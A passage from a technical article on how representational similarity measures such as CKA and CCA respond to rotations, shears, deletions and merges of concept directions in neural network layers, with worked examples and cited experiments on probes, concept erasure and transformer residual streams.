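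Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, draw the same arrangement with two concepts, "cat" and "happy". The concepts' vectors are not at right angles to each other, but each probe is at right angles to the other concept's vector, and both probes read their concepts perfectly. They also prove that, with enough dimensions and only a few concepts in each input, the probes can still work when all the concepts' vectors point in nearly the same direction and each probe is almost at right angles to its own concept's vector.

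Under a stronger shear, where unit 2 carries 10a + b, the mean differences for a and b are only 6 degrees apart, and the probe for b, (−10, 1), is 84 degrees from b's own mean difference. CCA is still 1, while CKA is 0.71. The probe for b is now ten times as long, so any noise added to the units after the shear has about ten times the effect on the probe's score. Garg and colleagues show that such arrangements depend on long vectors, because if every concept vector and every probe has length 1, each probe must line up with its own concept to read it accurately.

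### Converting one estimate into the other

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes this problem in brain recordings. In its example, one measurement channel picks up a signal of interest plus a strong distractor, such as the heartbeat, and a second channel picks up only the distractor. The best classifier subtracts the second channel from the first, so it gives both channels equally large weights. A reader who took a large weight as evidence of the signal would wrongly conclude that both channels contain it. This is the same shear as in the four-example layer, with b as the signal and a as the heartbeat.

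As a remedy, Haufe and colleagues convert classifier weights into a pattern that shows where the signal is. For a single concept, this amounts to multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the data. In the sheared layer, that matrix is proportional to the one with rows (4, 4) and (4, 8). Multiplying by this matrix turns the probe for b, (−1, 1), into (0, 4), and the probe for a, (1, 0), into (4, 4). Each result points along the difference in means for its concept.

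Converting probe weights into a displacement requires the data as well as the weights. Yao and colleagues prove that no fixed rule can do this from the weights alone and stay consistent under every invertible linear map. Using probe weights directly as a steering vector therefore relies on an extra assumption about the layer's geometry. In the sheared layer, adding the probe weights for b, (−1, 1), to an example's activations raises its score for b by 2 but lowers its score for a by 1. Adding the difference in means for b, (0, 2), also raises the score for b by 2 but does not change the score for a.

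Trained probes also do not always follow the second rule. Researchers often add a penalty on large weights, and Yao and colleagues point out that with the usual squared penalty, the rule holds for orthogonal transformations but fails for general invertible maps. For example, in ridge regression, which is linear regression with this penalty, a penalty strength of 4 makes the probe for b in the sheared layer point along (−1, 2) instead of (−1, 1). As the penalty grows, the probe's direction approaches (0, 1), the direction of the difference in means. Two laboratories with the same activations could report different turns for the same concept if they used different penalties.

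### The length of a steering vector

Uniform rescaling doesn't rotate concept directions, but it does change the relative effect of a steering vector. If Y = cX, a mean difference becomes c times as long and the probe weights become 1/c times as long. For example, multiplying a layer's activations by 10 leaves CKA and every cosine at 1. A steering vector from the original layer still points in the right direction, but it moves the activations only a tenth as far relative to their size.

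Yao and colleagues note that activations in the residual stream grow in length from layer to layer, so a fixed steering strength does not have the same effect at every layer. They cite a study of how language models refuse requests, in which the researchers added a mean-difference vector to the activations at its full length in one experiment and removed its direction in another. Only the first result depends on the vector's length.

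### A random rotation in 768 dimensions

Real layers have hundreds or thousands of units. In that many dimensions, unlike in two, a typical rotation turns nearly every direction roughly 90 degrees from where it started.

If a layer of width p is rotated at random, with all orientations equally likely, a concept direction of length 1 becomes a random unit vector u. If we choose the axes so that the old direction is axis 1, the cosine between the old and new directions is the first coordinate of u. It averages zero because u and −u are equally likely. The squares of all p coordinates add up to 1 and have the same average, so each averages 1/p, and the cosine has a standard deviation of 1/√p.

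For p = 768, a common width for small language models, the standard deviation of the cosine is about 0.036. About 95% of the cosines lie between −0.07 and 0.07, so the angles are between 86 and 94 degrees. For random vectors with entries of ±1/√p, Garg and colleagues use a standard bound which says that the chance of a cosine beyond ±μ is at most 2exp(−pμ²/2). With p = 768, the chance of a cosine beyond ±0.2 is less than one in two million.

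Randomly renumbering the units has the same effect as a random rotation on any direction whose entries average zero and spread over many units. The cosine between the old and new directions has a standard deviation of 1/√(p − 1), which is also 0.036. In both cases, CKA is exactly 1, and so is the cosine between each concept's old and new scores. Two concept directions with a cosine of 0.6 before the rotation still have a cosine of 0.6 after it.

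In *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, Han (2026) took 896-dimensional activations from layer 12 of the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B and rotated them in steps, from no rotation to a fully random one. The average squared distance between an activation and its rotated copy rose from 0 to about 700,000, while CKA stayed at 1 to machine precision.

The later layers of a network also read activations along fixed directions, as a probe does. Han shows that rotating a layer's activations changes the network's output unless one also rotates the weights that read them. A related experiment took a corrupted language model and trained its layers to match those of the intact model until CKA reached about 0.99. The model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, was still 100 to 10,000 times worse than the intact model's. Han attributes the failure to the fact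 that CKA does not fix the choice of coordinates. A CKA of 0.99 also allows other errors, so the experiment does not isolate rotation as the cause, but it does show that matching the score was not enough to make the activations usable.

Wide layers also allow CKA to fall further while concept directions stay fixed. In a layer of 768 uncorrelated units with equal variance, multiplying one unit by a very large factor leaves the direction of every concept that lies along a single unit unchanged, but CKA with the original layer falls towards 1/√768, or about 0.036. *Contravariance Theory* proves that pairs of network layers can compute the same function while their linear CKA tends to zero, and lists unequal scaling and duplicated features among the causes. High CKA is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for concept directions to stay fixed.

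### What each kind of change preserves

Projecting onto a concept's mean difference gives the same scores before and after a rotation, since XQ(Qᵀd) = Xd. A general invertible map can change these scores. In the sheared layer, projecting onto b's new mean difference, (0, 2), gives (4, 0, 0, −4), compared with (2, −2, 2, −2) in the original layer. Examples 2 and 3 now tie, although only one of them has b. A probe with weights (−1, 1) still separates them, so b remains linearly readable, but only if the probe is refitted to the sheared layer.

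| Property | Rotation and uniform rescaling (CKA stays at 1) | Any invertible linear map (CCA stays at 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Some linear probe gives the same concept scores | Preserved | Preserved |
| Angles between concept directions in the same layer | Preserved | Can change |
| Angle between a concept's probe and its mean difference | Preserved | Can change |
| Relative distances between examples | Preserved | Can change |
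| Share of the layer's variance along each concept direction | Preserved | Can change |
| Position of a concept direction in activation space | Can change | Can change |
| Accuracy of an old probe without refitting | Can change | Can change |

For practical purposes, a concept keeps only its linear readability under an invertible map, though Yao and colleagues note that a few other linear relations, including equal offsets, also survive. In the original layer, adding b changes the activations by (0, 2) whether or not a is present. After the shear, the change from adding b still does not depend on a. Equal offsets also appear in word-vector analogies, where the step from "man" to "woman" roughly equals the step from "king" to "queen".

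Readability alone does not determine the geometry of concepts. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (2024), which presents a theory of when a model's concepts can be recovered from data, points out that knowing a concept's value on every example does not fix its vector.

Yao and colleagues also list the largest class of changes that leaves each of several common measurements the same. For both linear CKA and the cosine between two directions in one layer, that class consists of rotations, reflections, uniform rescaling and constant shifts. A CKA of 1 is therefore strong evidence about how a layer's concepts lie relative to one another. But the cosine between directions in two different layers changes when only one of the layers is rotated. Yao and colleagues warn that researchers often carry a direction from one layer to another unchanged because the layers have the same width, even though equal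 width does not make their coordinates equivalent.

### Moving a concept and reassigning its examples

Moving a concept to another axis is an operation on the columns of X and does not affect CCA or CKA. Changing which examples have the concept is an operation on the rows, and it generally does affect them.

Exchanging the activations of examples 2 and 4 gives the rows (1, 1), (−1, −1), (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Unit 2 still carries b. Unit 1 now carries a concept present in examples 1 and 4, instead of a, which is present in examples 1 and 2. This new concept has the same direction that a had, so the cosine between the two directions is 1, but CCA and CKA both fall to 0.5. The concept a no longer has a difference in means, since the examples with and without it both average (0, 0), and no linear probe can classify all four examples correctly by a.

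Exchanging examples 2 and 3 in the four-example layer is an exception. It gives (1, 1), (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, −1), the same matrix that swapping the units produced, so CKA stays at 1. The activations are the same whether *a* moved to unit 2 or unit 1 came to represent a different set of examples, so we need the labels to tell which happened. Such coincidences occur because the four points form a square, which is highly symmetric.

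Thousands of activations from a real layer hardly ever have a symmetry like this, so reordering the examples almost always changes the Gram matrix. A high CKA score is therefore good evidence against a wholesale reassignment of examples, if there are enough of them. In the four-example layer, each concept accounts for half of the variance, so reassigning one of them cut the score by half. Reassigning a concept with a smaller share of the variance would lower the score less.

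## Can a single concept move or disappear without lowering the score much?

A single concept can move or disappear without lowering CKA much if it accounts for little of the layer's variance. CKA stays at exactly 1 when all the concepts rotate together, and falls when one moves relative to the others. The drop is large in the four-example layer because each concept accounts for half of the variance. In a layer with a hundred directions of equal variance, two concepts can merge completely and linear CKA will still be 0.99.

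### How the two scores weight a layer's directions

Let vᵢ be the variance of X along its i-th principal component, and let uᵢ be the pattern of values which that component takes across the examples, rescaled to length 1. Let v′ⱼ and u′ⱼ be the same quantities for Y. In this notation, the formulas that Kornblith and colleagues derive are

CKA(X, Y) = Σᵢⱼ vᵢ v′ⱼ (uᵢ · u′ⱼ)² / (√Σᵢ vᵢ² × √Σⱼ v′ⱼ²)

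R²_CCA = Σᵢⱼ (uᵢ · u′ⱼ)² / p₁

Apart from scaling, the CCA and CKA formulas differ only in that CKA weights each overlap between two components by the product of their variances. If a component has a tenth of another's variance in both layers, the overlap between its copies in the two layers counts a hundredth as much as the other component's.

Suppose one direction holds half of a layer's variance and 99 others share the rest equally. If we replace all 99 with unrelated noise of the same variance, then with plenty of examples, CKA between the original and altered layers is still 0.99, while CCA falls to about 0.01. Real layers can be lopsided in this way. *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) cites several earlier studies in which a few outlier dimensions carried a disproportionate share of the variance in language models.

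### Deleting a concept

Suppose that concept c lies along one principal component of X, with variance v_c, and that Y is a copy of X with that component set to zero. All the other components match their copies perfectly. The numerator of CKA is therefore Σv² − v_c², and the denominator is √Σv² × √(Σv² − v_c²), which gives

CKA = √(1 − v_c² / Σv²).

Deleting one of 50 equal directions gives √(1 − 1/50), or 0.990. Deleting b from the four-example layer gives √(1 − 1/2), or 0.71. CCA stays at exactly 1 in both cases, because the original can reproduce everything that is left. (Software that divides by the number of units, not by the dimensions that remain, would return 0.98 and 0.5.)

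The same value is an upper limit on CKA for any layer that has lost the concept. If no unit in Y correlates with the concept scores, Y's Gram matrix can overlap only with the part of X's Gram matrix that remains after the deletion. The cosine between the two matrices then can't exceed the size of that part divided by the size of the whole, which is the square root above. So a CKA above this value guarantees that Y retains some linear trace of the concept, though the trace may be too weak to use.

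The participation ratio, R = (Σv)² / Σv², measures how evenly a layer's variance is spread across directions. It equals the number of directions when all of them have the same variance, and it is smaller when a few dominate. Deleting a concept that holds a share f of the total variance gives CKA = √(1 − f²R). Raju (2026), in *Geometric Stability*, measured participation ratios in 170 pretrained vision models and found an average of about 52 on one standard image dataset.

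A concept can also give way to noise instead of vanishing. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, replaced one principal component with random values of equal variance. They show that CKA then becomes approximately 1 − v_c² / Σv², a drop about twice as large as the one from deletion when both are small. They also derive the effect on the angular version of the Procrustes distance, rescaled so that 1 is a perfect match. That score depends on v_c / Σv, without the square, and its slope is steep near 1. For a layer with a participation ratio of 50, the formulas give these values:

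| Concept's share of variance | CKA after deletion | CKA after replacement with noise | Angular Procrustes score after replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | above 0.9999 | above 0.9999 | 0.97 |
| 1% | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.91 |
| 5% | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

CKA can be 0.99 here even when a concept that holds 2% of the variance is completely lost. Rare concepts are especially easy to miss. If a direction carries only one yes-or-no concept, its variance is q(1 − q) times the squared length of the difference in means, where q is the fraction of examples with the concept. For the same difference in means, a concept present in 1% of examples has about 25 times less variance than one present in half of them, and deleting it lowers CKA about 640 times less.

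Raju ran a deletion of this kind on synthetic data whose variances fell off as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. Removing the leading component, which holds about 61% of the variance, cut CKA to 0.27, close to the deletion formula's value of 0.28. By the same formula, removing the tenth component would have lowered CKA by 0.00005. When Raju added small amounts of noise only outside the components that explained 90% of the variance, CKA stayed above 0.999.

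### Turning one concept towards another

For relative movement, suppose a layer X has p uncorrelated directions of variance 1, with concept a on axis 1 and concept b on axis 2. We rotate a by an angle t towards b and leave every other direction in place, so a's contribution to the activations changes from (1, 0) to (cos t, sin t) on those two axes. The new layer is Y = XA, where A is the identity matrix except that its first row begins (cos t, sin t).

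The Gram matrix of Y is XAAᵀXᵀ. The matrix AAᵀ has 1 in every diagonal entry and sin t in the two entries that link a and b. Leaving out factors of n, which cancel, the numerator of CKA is p, and the two norms in the denominator are √p and √(p + 2 sin² t). This gives

CKA = 1 / √(1 + 2 sin² t / p).

| Turn of a | Angle left between a and b | CKA, p = 2 | CKA, p = 100 | CKA, p = 768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
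| 30° | 60° | 0.89 | 0.998 | 0.9997 |
| 45° | 45° | 0.82 | 0.995 | 0.9993 |
| 90° | 0° | 0.71 | 0.990 | 0.9987 |

At 90 degrees the two concepts have merged. Axis 2 carries a + b and axis 1 carries nothing, so examples with only concept a look the same along these axes as examples with only concept b. No linear probe can separate those examples, yet CKA in a hundred-dimensional layer is still 0.990, and CCA is 1 at every angle in the table, including 90 degrees.

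Smaller turns can weaken a probe without lowering its accuracy. After a turn of 45 degrees, the old probe for b outputs 0.71a + b. The sign is still correct for all four combinations of a and b, but for two of them the margin has shrunk from 1 to 0.29, so modest noise would cause errors.

If a and b have variances v_a and v_b and the layer's other directions have any variances at all, the same derivation gives

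CKA = 1 / √(1 + 2 v_a v_b sin² t / Σv²).

The drop depends on the product of the two variances, so the score falls only a little when a minor concept turns far towards a major one, and hardly at all when two minor concepts merge. These drops add up, however, and if all 100 directions in the equal-variance layer merged in pairs, CKA would fall to 0.71. High CKA is therefore good evidence that a layer's high-variance concepts have not been widely rearranged, but weak evidence about any particular concept.

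### Tests on trained networks

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, showed the effect in BERT base, a 2018 language model with 768 units per layer. They deleted principal components from its last layer, starting with the smallest, and at each stage trained a probe to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They counted a measure as detecting the deletion once the distance it gave between the damaged and original layers exceeded the distance it gave between networks that differed only in their random starting point.

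| Measure | Share of components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy at that point (80% at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

Guessing would give 50%. When CKA first detected a difference, only about 23 of the 768 components remained and the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over chance. PWCCA detected the change early but had a different weakness. In a separate test, the PWCCA distance between the seventh layers of two differently initialised networks was greater than the distance between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same network. Ding and colleagues concluded that Procrustes distance was the best balance. The percentages depend on their baseline, since the measures would have detected changes earlier if the networks had varied less between random starts.

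Cloos and colleagues started with random noise and adjusted it by gradient ascent until its similarity to recordings from monkeys' brains was close to the maximum. In one of the five datasets, recorded from the frontal eye field, the monkeys had to attend to either the colour or the motion of moving dots. Even when CKA was near 1, a decoder identified which feature the monkeys had to attend to less accurately from the synthetic data than from the recordings. The optimisation had reproduced the high-variance components first and the lower-variance ones only very late. When they optimised CKA and angular Procrustes similarity jointly on this dataset, a high Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA, but not the reverse.

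Deleting components removes many things at once. Concept erasure is closer to the case of a single concept, because it edits the activations so that a linear probe can no longer read one chosen concept. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, compared several erasure methods and measured CKA between the activations before and after. Two of their datasets are particularly useful here:

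- Jigsaw contains online comments. The task is to detect toxic ones, and the concept to erase is whether a comment mentions gender or sexual orientation.
- Waterbirds contains pictures of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds, and the concept to erase is the background.

The table gives results for four linear erasure methods (INLP, LEACE, RLACE and LEOPARD). Leakage is how well a newly trained probe can still read the erased concept, from 0% (guessing) to 100% (perfect). Worst-group accuracy is the lowest task accuracy among the four combinations of task label and concept label.

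| | Jigsaw, before | Jigsaw, after | Waterbirds, before | Waterbirds, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA with the original | 100% | about 99% | 100% | 85–86% |
| Linear leakage | 41.6% | under 10% | 80.2% | under 10% |
| Non-linear leakage | 42.8% | 31–36% | 79.8% | 71–75% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 53.3% | 52.6–55.6% | 56.5% | 13.7–27.9% |
| Overall task accuracy | 71.6% | 65.8–67.6% | 89.0% | 85.2–85.7% |

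The clearest change on Jigsaw was in the erased concept itself, which lost most of its linear readability while CKA stayed at about 99%. A non-linear probe could still recover much of the concept. Overall accuracy fell by four to six points. Pont and Garth also cite these results as evidence that erasure badly degraded the information that the worst-off groups needed, but the baseline does not support that reading, because worst-group accuracy was already 53.3% before erasure.

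On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy collapsed, and CKA fell further than it did on the comments dataset. By the deletion formula, the CKA of 0.86 on Waterbirds corresponds to deleting a direction with about 26% of the layer's summed squared variances, and the CKA of 0.99 on the comments to deleting one with about 2%. The comparison is rough, because these methods don't simply delete one principal component, but it fits the idea that the background accounts for much more of the variation between bird pictures than mentions of gender do between comments.

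### Do concepts lie in low-variance directions?

If concepts tended to occupy a layer's lowest-variance directions, CKA would miss changes to them even more often than the examples with equal variances suggest. The title of Acharya and colleagues' paper seems to claim that concepts do tend to occupy these directions. The researchers computed difference-in-means directions for 27 concepts defined by word pairs, such as male and female or country and capital, at the final layer of 17 language models. They then measured how each direction's squared length was distributed over axes ordered from high to low variance. On average, half of the squared length lay beyond the axes that accounted for the first 93% of the variance, compared with 76% for random directions.

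Acharya and colleagues, however, took their axes from the unembedding matrix, which turns the last layer's activations into a score for every word or word fragment in the vocabulary. They ordered the axes by how much the vocabulary's vectors vary along each one, whereas CKA's weights depend on how much the layer's activations vary over the chosen examples. The two orderings could differ, and they note that activation variance might show a different structure. The pattern also varies between models. In two of the 17, a small Llama model and OLMoE, the concept directions were less concentrated in the low-variance axes than random directions were.

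So this evidence does not establish that concepts lie in the directions to which CKA gives least weight, but the case against relying on CKA does not depend on that. In a 768-unit layer, a direction with an average share of the variance holds 1/768 of the total, and if the participation ratio is 50, deleting it would leave CKA at 0.99996. Deleting a concept would lower CKA noticeably only if its direction had unusually high variance, as the background seems to have had in Waterbirds. Anyone with the activations can check this for a particular concept by computing the variance along its direction.

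### The scores as averages over many readouts

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, explain the same limitation in terms of probes. They define a task as a vector z with one target value per example, such as +1 where a concept is present and −1 where it is absent. For each layer they find the best linear readout w, which maximises

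(1/n) zᵀXw − ½ wᵀGw.

The first term rewards scores that agree with the targets. The second is a penalty, and the matrix G determines what it penalises. The solution is w = (1/n) G⁻¹Xᵀz, so the readout's scores are K_X z, where K_X = (1/n) XG⁻¹Xᵀ. Doing the same for Y gives K_Y z. The agreement between the two layers on this one task is the inner product of the two sets of scores:

zᵀ K_X K_Y z.

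If the targets are random, independent across examples and of equal variance, the average agreement between the two layers is the trace of K_X K_Y. As with a cosine, we normalise this by dividing it by the square root of the product of each layer's average agreement with itself. The result is linear CKA if G is a multiple of the identity matrix, which penalises large weights. If G is instead the layer's own covariance matrix, which penalises large outputs, and the layers have equal width, the result is the mean squared CCA score.

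These two choices of G also give the two usual estimates of a concept direction. With the identity matrix, w is proportional to Xᵀz, which for a yes-or-no concept in centred data is the difference in means. With the covariance matrix, w is the weight vector of an ordinary regression probe. CKA therefore averages the agreement between difference-in-means readouts over random labellings of the examples, and CCA does the same for regression probes.

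The average agreement between two readouts over all labellings can be high even when they disagree on one of them. In the layer with 50 equal directions and one deleted, the readouts agree perfectly on 49 directions and not at all on the deleted one, and the normalised average is 0.990. In the hundred-dimensional layer where a turned by 45 degrees towards b, CKA is 0.995. But for the labels of a alone, the original layer's readout gives the scores a and the new layer's gives a + 0.71b, and the cosine between the two is only 0.82.

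Harvey and colleagues also give the lowest agreement over all tasks z of length 1, which is the smallest eigenvalue of ½(K_X K_Y + K_Y K_X). When there are more examples than units, this eigenvalue is never above zero, because some labellings can't be read from at least one of the layers. If it is negative, the two readouts tend to give opposite answers on the worst task. To study a particular concept, a researcher can instead put its labels into the single-task formula, as Harvey and colleagues suggest for comparisons driven by a specific hypothesis. The result still compares scores rather than directions, so a shared rotation doesn't change it either.

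### A low score without a moved concept

CKA can also fall sharply when concepts have hardly moved, as it did when one unit of the four-example layer was tripled. Raju cites a 2023 paper by Davari and colleagues for the broader finding that CKA can change substantially without a corresponding change in a model's behaviour.

Moving a single example is enough, as a short calculation shows. Take a layer X and shift example i by a very long vector, leaving the others alone. After centring, that one example dominates the new Gram matrix. As the shift grows, CKA with the original layer approaches

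||xᵢ||² / (||XᵀX||_F × (1 − 1/n)),

where xᵢ is the example's original row in X. If the layer has p uncorrelated directions of equal variance and the example has typical length, this limit is √p / (n − 1). With 100 directions and 2,000 examples it is 0.005.

The shift does not have to be infinite. In the same layer, moving one example by 10 times the typical length of an activation vector lowers CKA to about 0.86. A shift of 20 times lowers it to 0.43, and one of 100 times to 0.02. (These figures assume that the shift is at right angles to the example's original activations.)

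Suppose the shift is also at right angles to a concept probe's weights. All 2,000 concept scores then stay exactly the same, so the old probe works as well as before. If the concept lies along one of the layer's directions and half of the examples have it, a shift of 20 times turns its difference in means by about 6 degrees. CCA stays at about 0.99, because the outlier disturbs only one of the layer's hundred directions and CCA ignores the size of the disturbance. A researcher who finds an unexpectedly low CKA can test for such an outlier by removing the longest activation vectors and recomputing CKA.

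In a less artificial case, Raju compared ordinarily trained image classifiers with ones trained using sharpness-aware minimisation, a method that favours weights around which small changes do little harm. On a dataset with 100 classes, CKA between the two kinds was only about 0.77, although average accuracy stayed between 77% and 78% across all settings. A CKA well below 1 therefore need not mean a loss of function, though similar accuracy doesn't prove that the concept directions stayed the same.

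In Pont and Garth's experiments, adding a step before erasure lowered CKA but improved the result. The step separates the unwanted concept from the information needed for the task. On Jigsaw, with three of the linear methods, it lowered CKA from about 99% to between 89% and 90% and raised worst-group accuracy from about 53% to about 61%, while linear leakage stayed below 10%.

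## When is it right for a similarity measure to ignore rotation?

A similarity measure should ignore rotation when it compares separately trained networks, because they share no coordinates. It should detect rotation when it is used to test whether a direction found at one layer of a transformer still works at another. Those layers share coordinates, so a rotation between them changes what a saved direction measures. Most published arguments for the invariances of CCA and CKA concern whole layers, often in different networks, and apply only partly to one concept inside one network.

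### The argument for ignoring every invertible map

Raghu and colleagues argue for CCA from the premise that a layer matters only through what the next layer can do with it. The next layer begins by multiplying the activations X by its weights W. If we replace X with XA and W with A⁻¹W, the product is still XW and the network's output doesn't change. On this view, a measure that distinguishes X from XA detects a difference that doesn't matter.

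Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, start from the more general principle that a measure should ignore exactly those changes that leave a model's output probabilities the same. They study models that score each possible output y, such as the next word, by the inner product f(x)·g(y), where f(x) is the final activation vector for input x and g(y) is the unembedding vector for y. Suppose two such models give identical probabilities, and the vectors of one of them span the whole space. Then f(x) = Af′(x) for some invertible A, and g(y) is the inverse transpose of A times g′(y), plus a shift that is the same for every y. Mean differences transform by A, as the activations do, and probe weights transform by its inverse transpose.

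The theorem supports ignoring an invertible map only when the unembedding changes to match. CCA is computed from the activations alone, so it is also 1 when the unembedding has not changed and the two models give different outputs. The theorem also requires identical probabilities. Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models can have almost the same probabilities while no linear map brings one model's final activations close to the other's. In their construction, the clusters of activations for different answers are arranged differently in each model, and the unembedding vectors are so long that both models are nearly certain of the same answer. They also found this kind of dissimilarity between real image classifiers with similar accuracy.

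### The argument for stopping at rotation

Kornblith and colleagues argue that a similarity measure should consider how a network learns as well as what its next layer could compute, and gradient descent does not treat X and XA alike. In linear regression with step size η, each step multiplies the error along a principal component with variance v by 1 − ηv. With η = 0.5, ten steps leave 0.1% of the initial error along a component with variance 1, but 95% along one with variance 0.01. Multiplying the second component by 10 would make the network learn it as fast as the first. An invertible map can therefore change what a network learns in a given time, even if it doesn't change what the network could compute.

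Inserting a fixed rotation Q into a network with Gaussian starting weights leaves the distribution of training outcomes unchanged. If the inputs X become XQ and the starting weights w become Qᵀw, every gradient step rotates in the same way, so the predictions stay the same throughout training. Both sets of starting weights are equally likely, because Gaussian weights are equally likely in every orientation.

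This argument applies to plain gradient descent, but developers train most large language models with optimisers from the Adam family, which adjust the step size for each weight separately. Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026) note in *ARO* that the geometry behind such steps depends on the choice of axes. So for language models, the case for ignoring rotation has to rest more on the architecture than on training.

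Kornblith and colleagues also argue that variance carries information. Networks trained from different random starting points have similar leading principal components. Those components largely determine the distances between examples, which are useful in practice, for instance for judging whether two images look alike. CCA cannot distinguish a pair of networks that agree only on large components from a pair that agree only on the same number of small ones. CKA's weighting by variance is a drawback for studying a single concept, however, because a low-variance concept can disappear with almost no change in the score.

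### The layer-matching test

Kornblith and colleagues supported their case by running their layer-matching test on ten separately trained image classifiers with ten layers each. A measure was correct for a given layer if the layer at the same position in another network got the highest similarity score.

| Measure | Correct layer found |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
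| Linear CKA without its denominator | 22.2% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% |
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% |

Guessing would give about 10%. The third row shows that ignoring rotation is not enough to pass, since CKA without its denominator also ignores rotation but is sensitive to the overall size of the activations. Differences in layer width probably explain part of CCA's failure, since every measure did much better than guessing in the translation networks, where all layers have the same width.

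The test is good evidence that CKA can find corresponding layers despite differences between networks. It provides little evidence about a concept inside one network, because it involves no concept directions and scores a measure only on how well it matches whole layers. A measure could match every layer correctly without showing whether a direction from layer 5 works at layer 6.

### Why a transformer's residual stream can be rotated

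For transformers, the architecture supplies a more exact argument. Before each block reads the residual stream, many models apply RMSNorm, which divides the vector x by the root mean square of its entries. Its output is n(x) = √p x/||x||, where p is the width of the stream. A rotation does not change the length of x, so n(xQ) = n(x)Q. We can use this to rotate the whole stream without affecting the output:

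1. RMSNorm usually also multiplies each unit by a learned factor. Move these factors into the weight matrices that come next, so that only the division by length remains.
2. Multiply every vector that enters the stream at the start by Q. The stream is now xQ instead of x.
3. Replace each matrix W that reads the stream with QᵀW. The block then receives n(x)QQᵀW = n(x)W, exactly as before, so nothing inside it changes.
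4. Multiply each matrix that writes to the stream by Q. The block now adds yQ instead of y, and the new stream is xQ + yQ = (x + y)Q.
5. After the last block, replace the unembedding U with QᵀU. The scores for the next word are n(x)QQᵀU = n(x)U, the same as before.

In *QuaRot*, Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024) applied this procedure to Llama 2 models as a step towards storing them in 4-bit numbers. A random orthogonal matrix left the models' output unchanged but removed the unusually large activations that make such compression difficult.

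Step 4 works only if every block uses the same Q. Suppose the stream is (1, 0) and a block adds (0, 1), giving (1, 1). If we rotate only the block's output by 90 degrees, it adds (−1, 0) and the sum is (0, 0). No later rotation can turn (0, 0) into (1, 1). Gong and colleagues checked this on a small, untrained transformer. One shared rotation left its predictions essentially unchanged, while giving each weight matrix its own rotation shifted them significantly. Replacing RMSNorm with LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the entries, broke the symmetry very slightly.

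The layers of a model must share one rotation because each block adds its output to the residual stream. If each block's output replaced the stream instead, every layer could have its own rotation, and even the layers of a single model would share no coordinates.

The symmetry also does not extend to stretching or shearing. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, prove that a matrix reading the stream after normalisation can undo a linear change only if that change is a rotation or reflection, possibly with uniform rescaling. For example, suppose we double unit 1 of a two-unit stream. After normalisation, (1, 0) and (0, 1) come out the same as before, so a matrix that recovers both must leave every vector unchanged. But (1, 1) now comes out as (1.26, 0.63) instead of (1, 1), so no matrix can undo the doubling.

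Linear CKA therefore ignores exactly the changes that can be harmless to a residual stream. CCA ignores other changes as well, which is too much even for a comparison of two separate models.

### Two models, or two layers of one model

Nielsen and colleagues' principle gives different answers in these two cases. Rotating the whole residual stream of model 1 does not change its output, but changes the cosine between a direction in model 1 and a direction in model 2. That cosine therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates and has no meaning until the two models are aligned.

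If d and d′ are directions from two layers of the same model, rotating the residual stream turns both by the same Q, so their cosine stays the same. The cosine is therefore the same in every equivalent version of the model. CKA doesn't change even if each layer is rotated separately, but the transformer's symmetry allows only one rotation shared by all layers. So when CKA compares layers within a model, it ignores differences that the symmetry can't produce.

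The model also has to compute any rotation between two layers. Blocks only add to the residual stream, so turning (1, 0) into (0, 1) means adding (−1, 1), which removes the old component and writes a new one. An unembedding vector (1, 0) would give the activation a score of 1 before the rotation and 0 after it. A saved probe or steering vector would also fail, as it did when the four-example layer's units were swapped.

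When a concept direction rotates during training, the later layers may well learn to read the new direction, in which case the model has lost nothing. But training does not update a probe or steering vector that an observer saved earlier. Ignoring rotation is therefore reasonable if we want to know whether the information is still available to the model, but not if we want to know whether the saved vector still works.

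*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) tests a sparse autoencoder on two training checkpoints of a small language model, Pythia-70m. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a large set of directions, ideally one per feature. This one explained 0.91 of the variance on the checkpoint it was trained on. On the other checkpoint, its explained variance was −0.86, which is worse than always predicting the average activation. A fitted rotation raised it to 0.73. This result comes from a single layer and a single pair of checkpoints, and in a companion post, *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann calls it the most dubious part of the experiment.

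### How separately trained models differ

McCann's main experiment compared nine Pythia-70m models trained from different random starting points. Procrustes alignment found the rotation R that best matched the residual-stream activations of pairs of models. If R is random and the residual stream has width p, the distance of R from the identity matrix, ||R − I||_F, should be close to √(2p), because the squared distance is 2p minus twice the sum of R's diagonal entries, which average zero. For p = 512 that is 32.00, and the measured average was 31.99. R's rotation angles also matched those of random rotations.

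These figures show that the models' coordinates are unrelated, but not that the models are rotated copies of each other. Procrustes alignment always returns some rotation, and the best fit between two layers with nothing in common would also look random. Evidence for a shared structure has to come from how well the rotation works:

| Test on Pythia-70m | Before rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
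| Variance explained by another model's autoencoder | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
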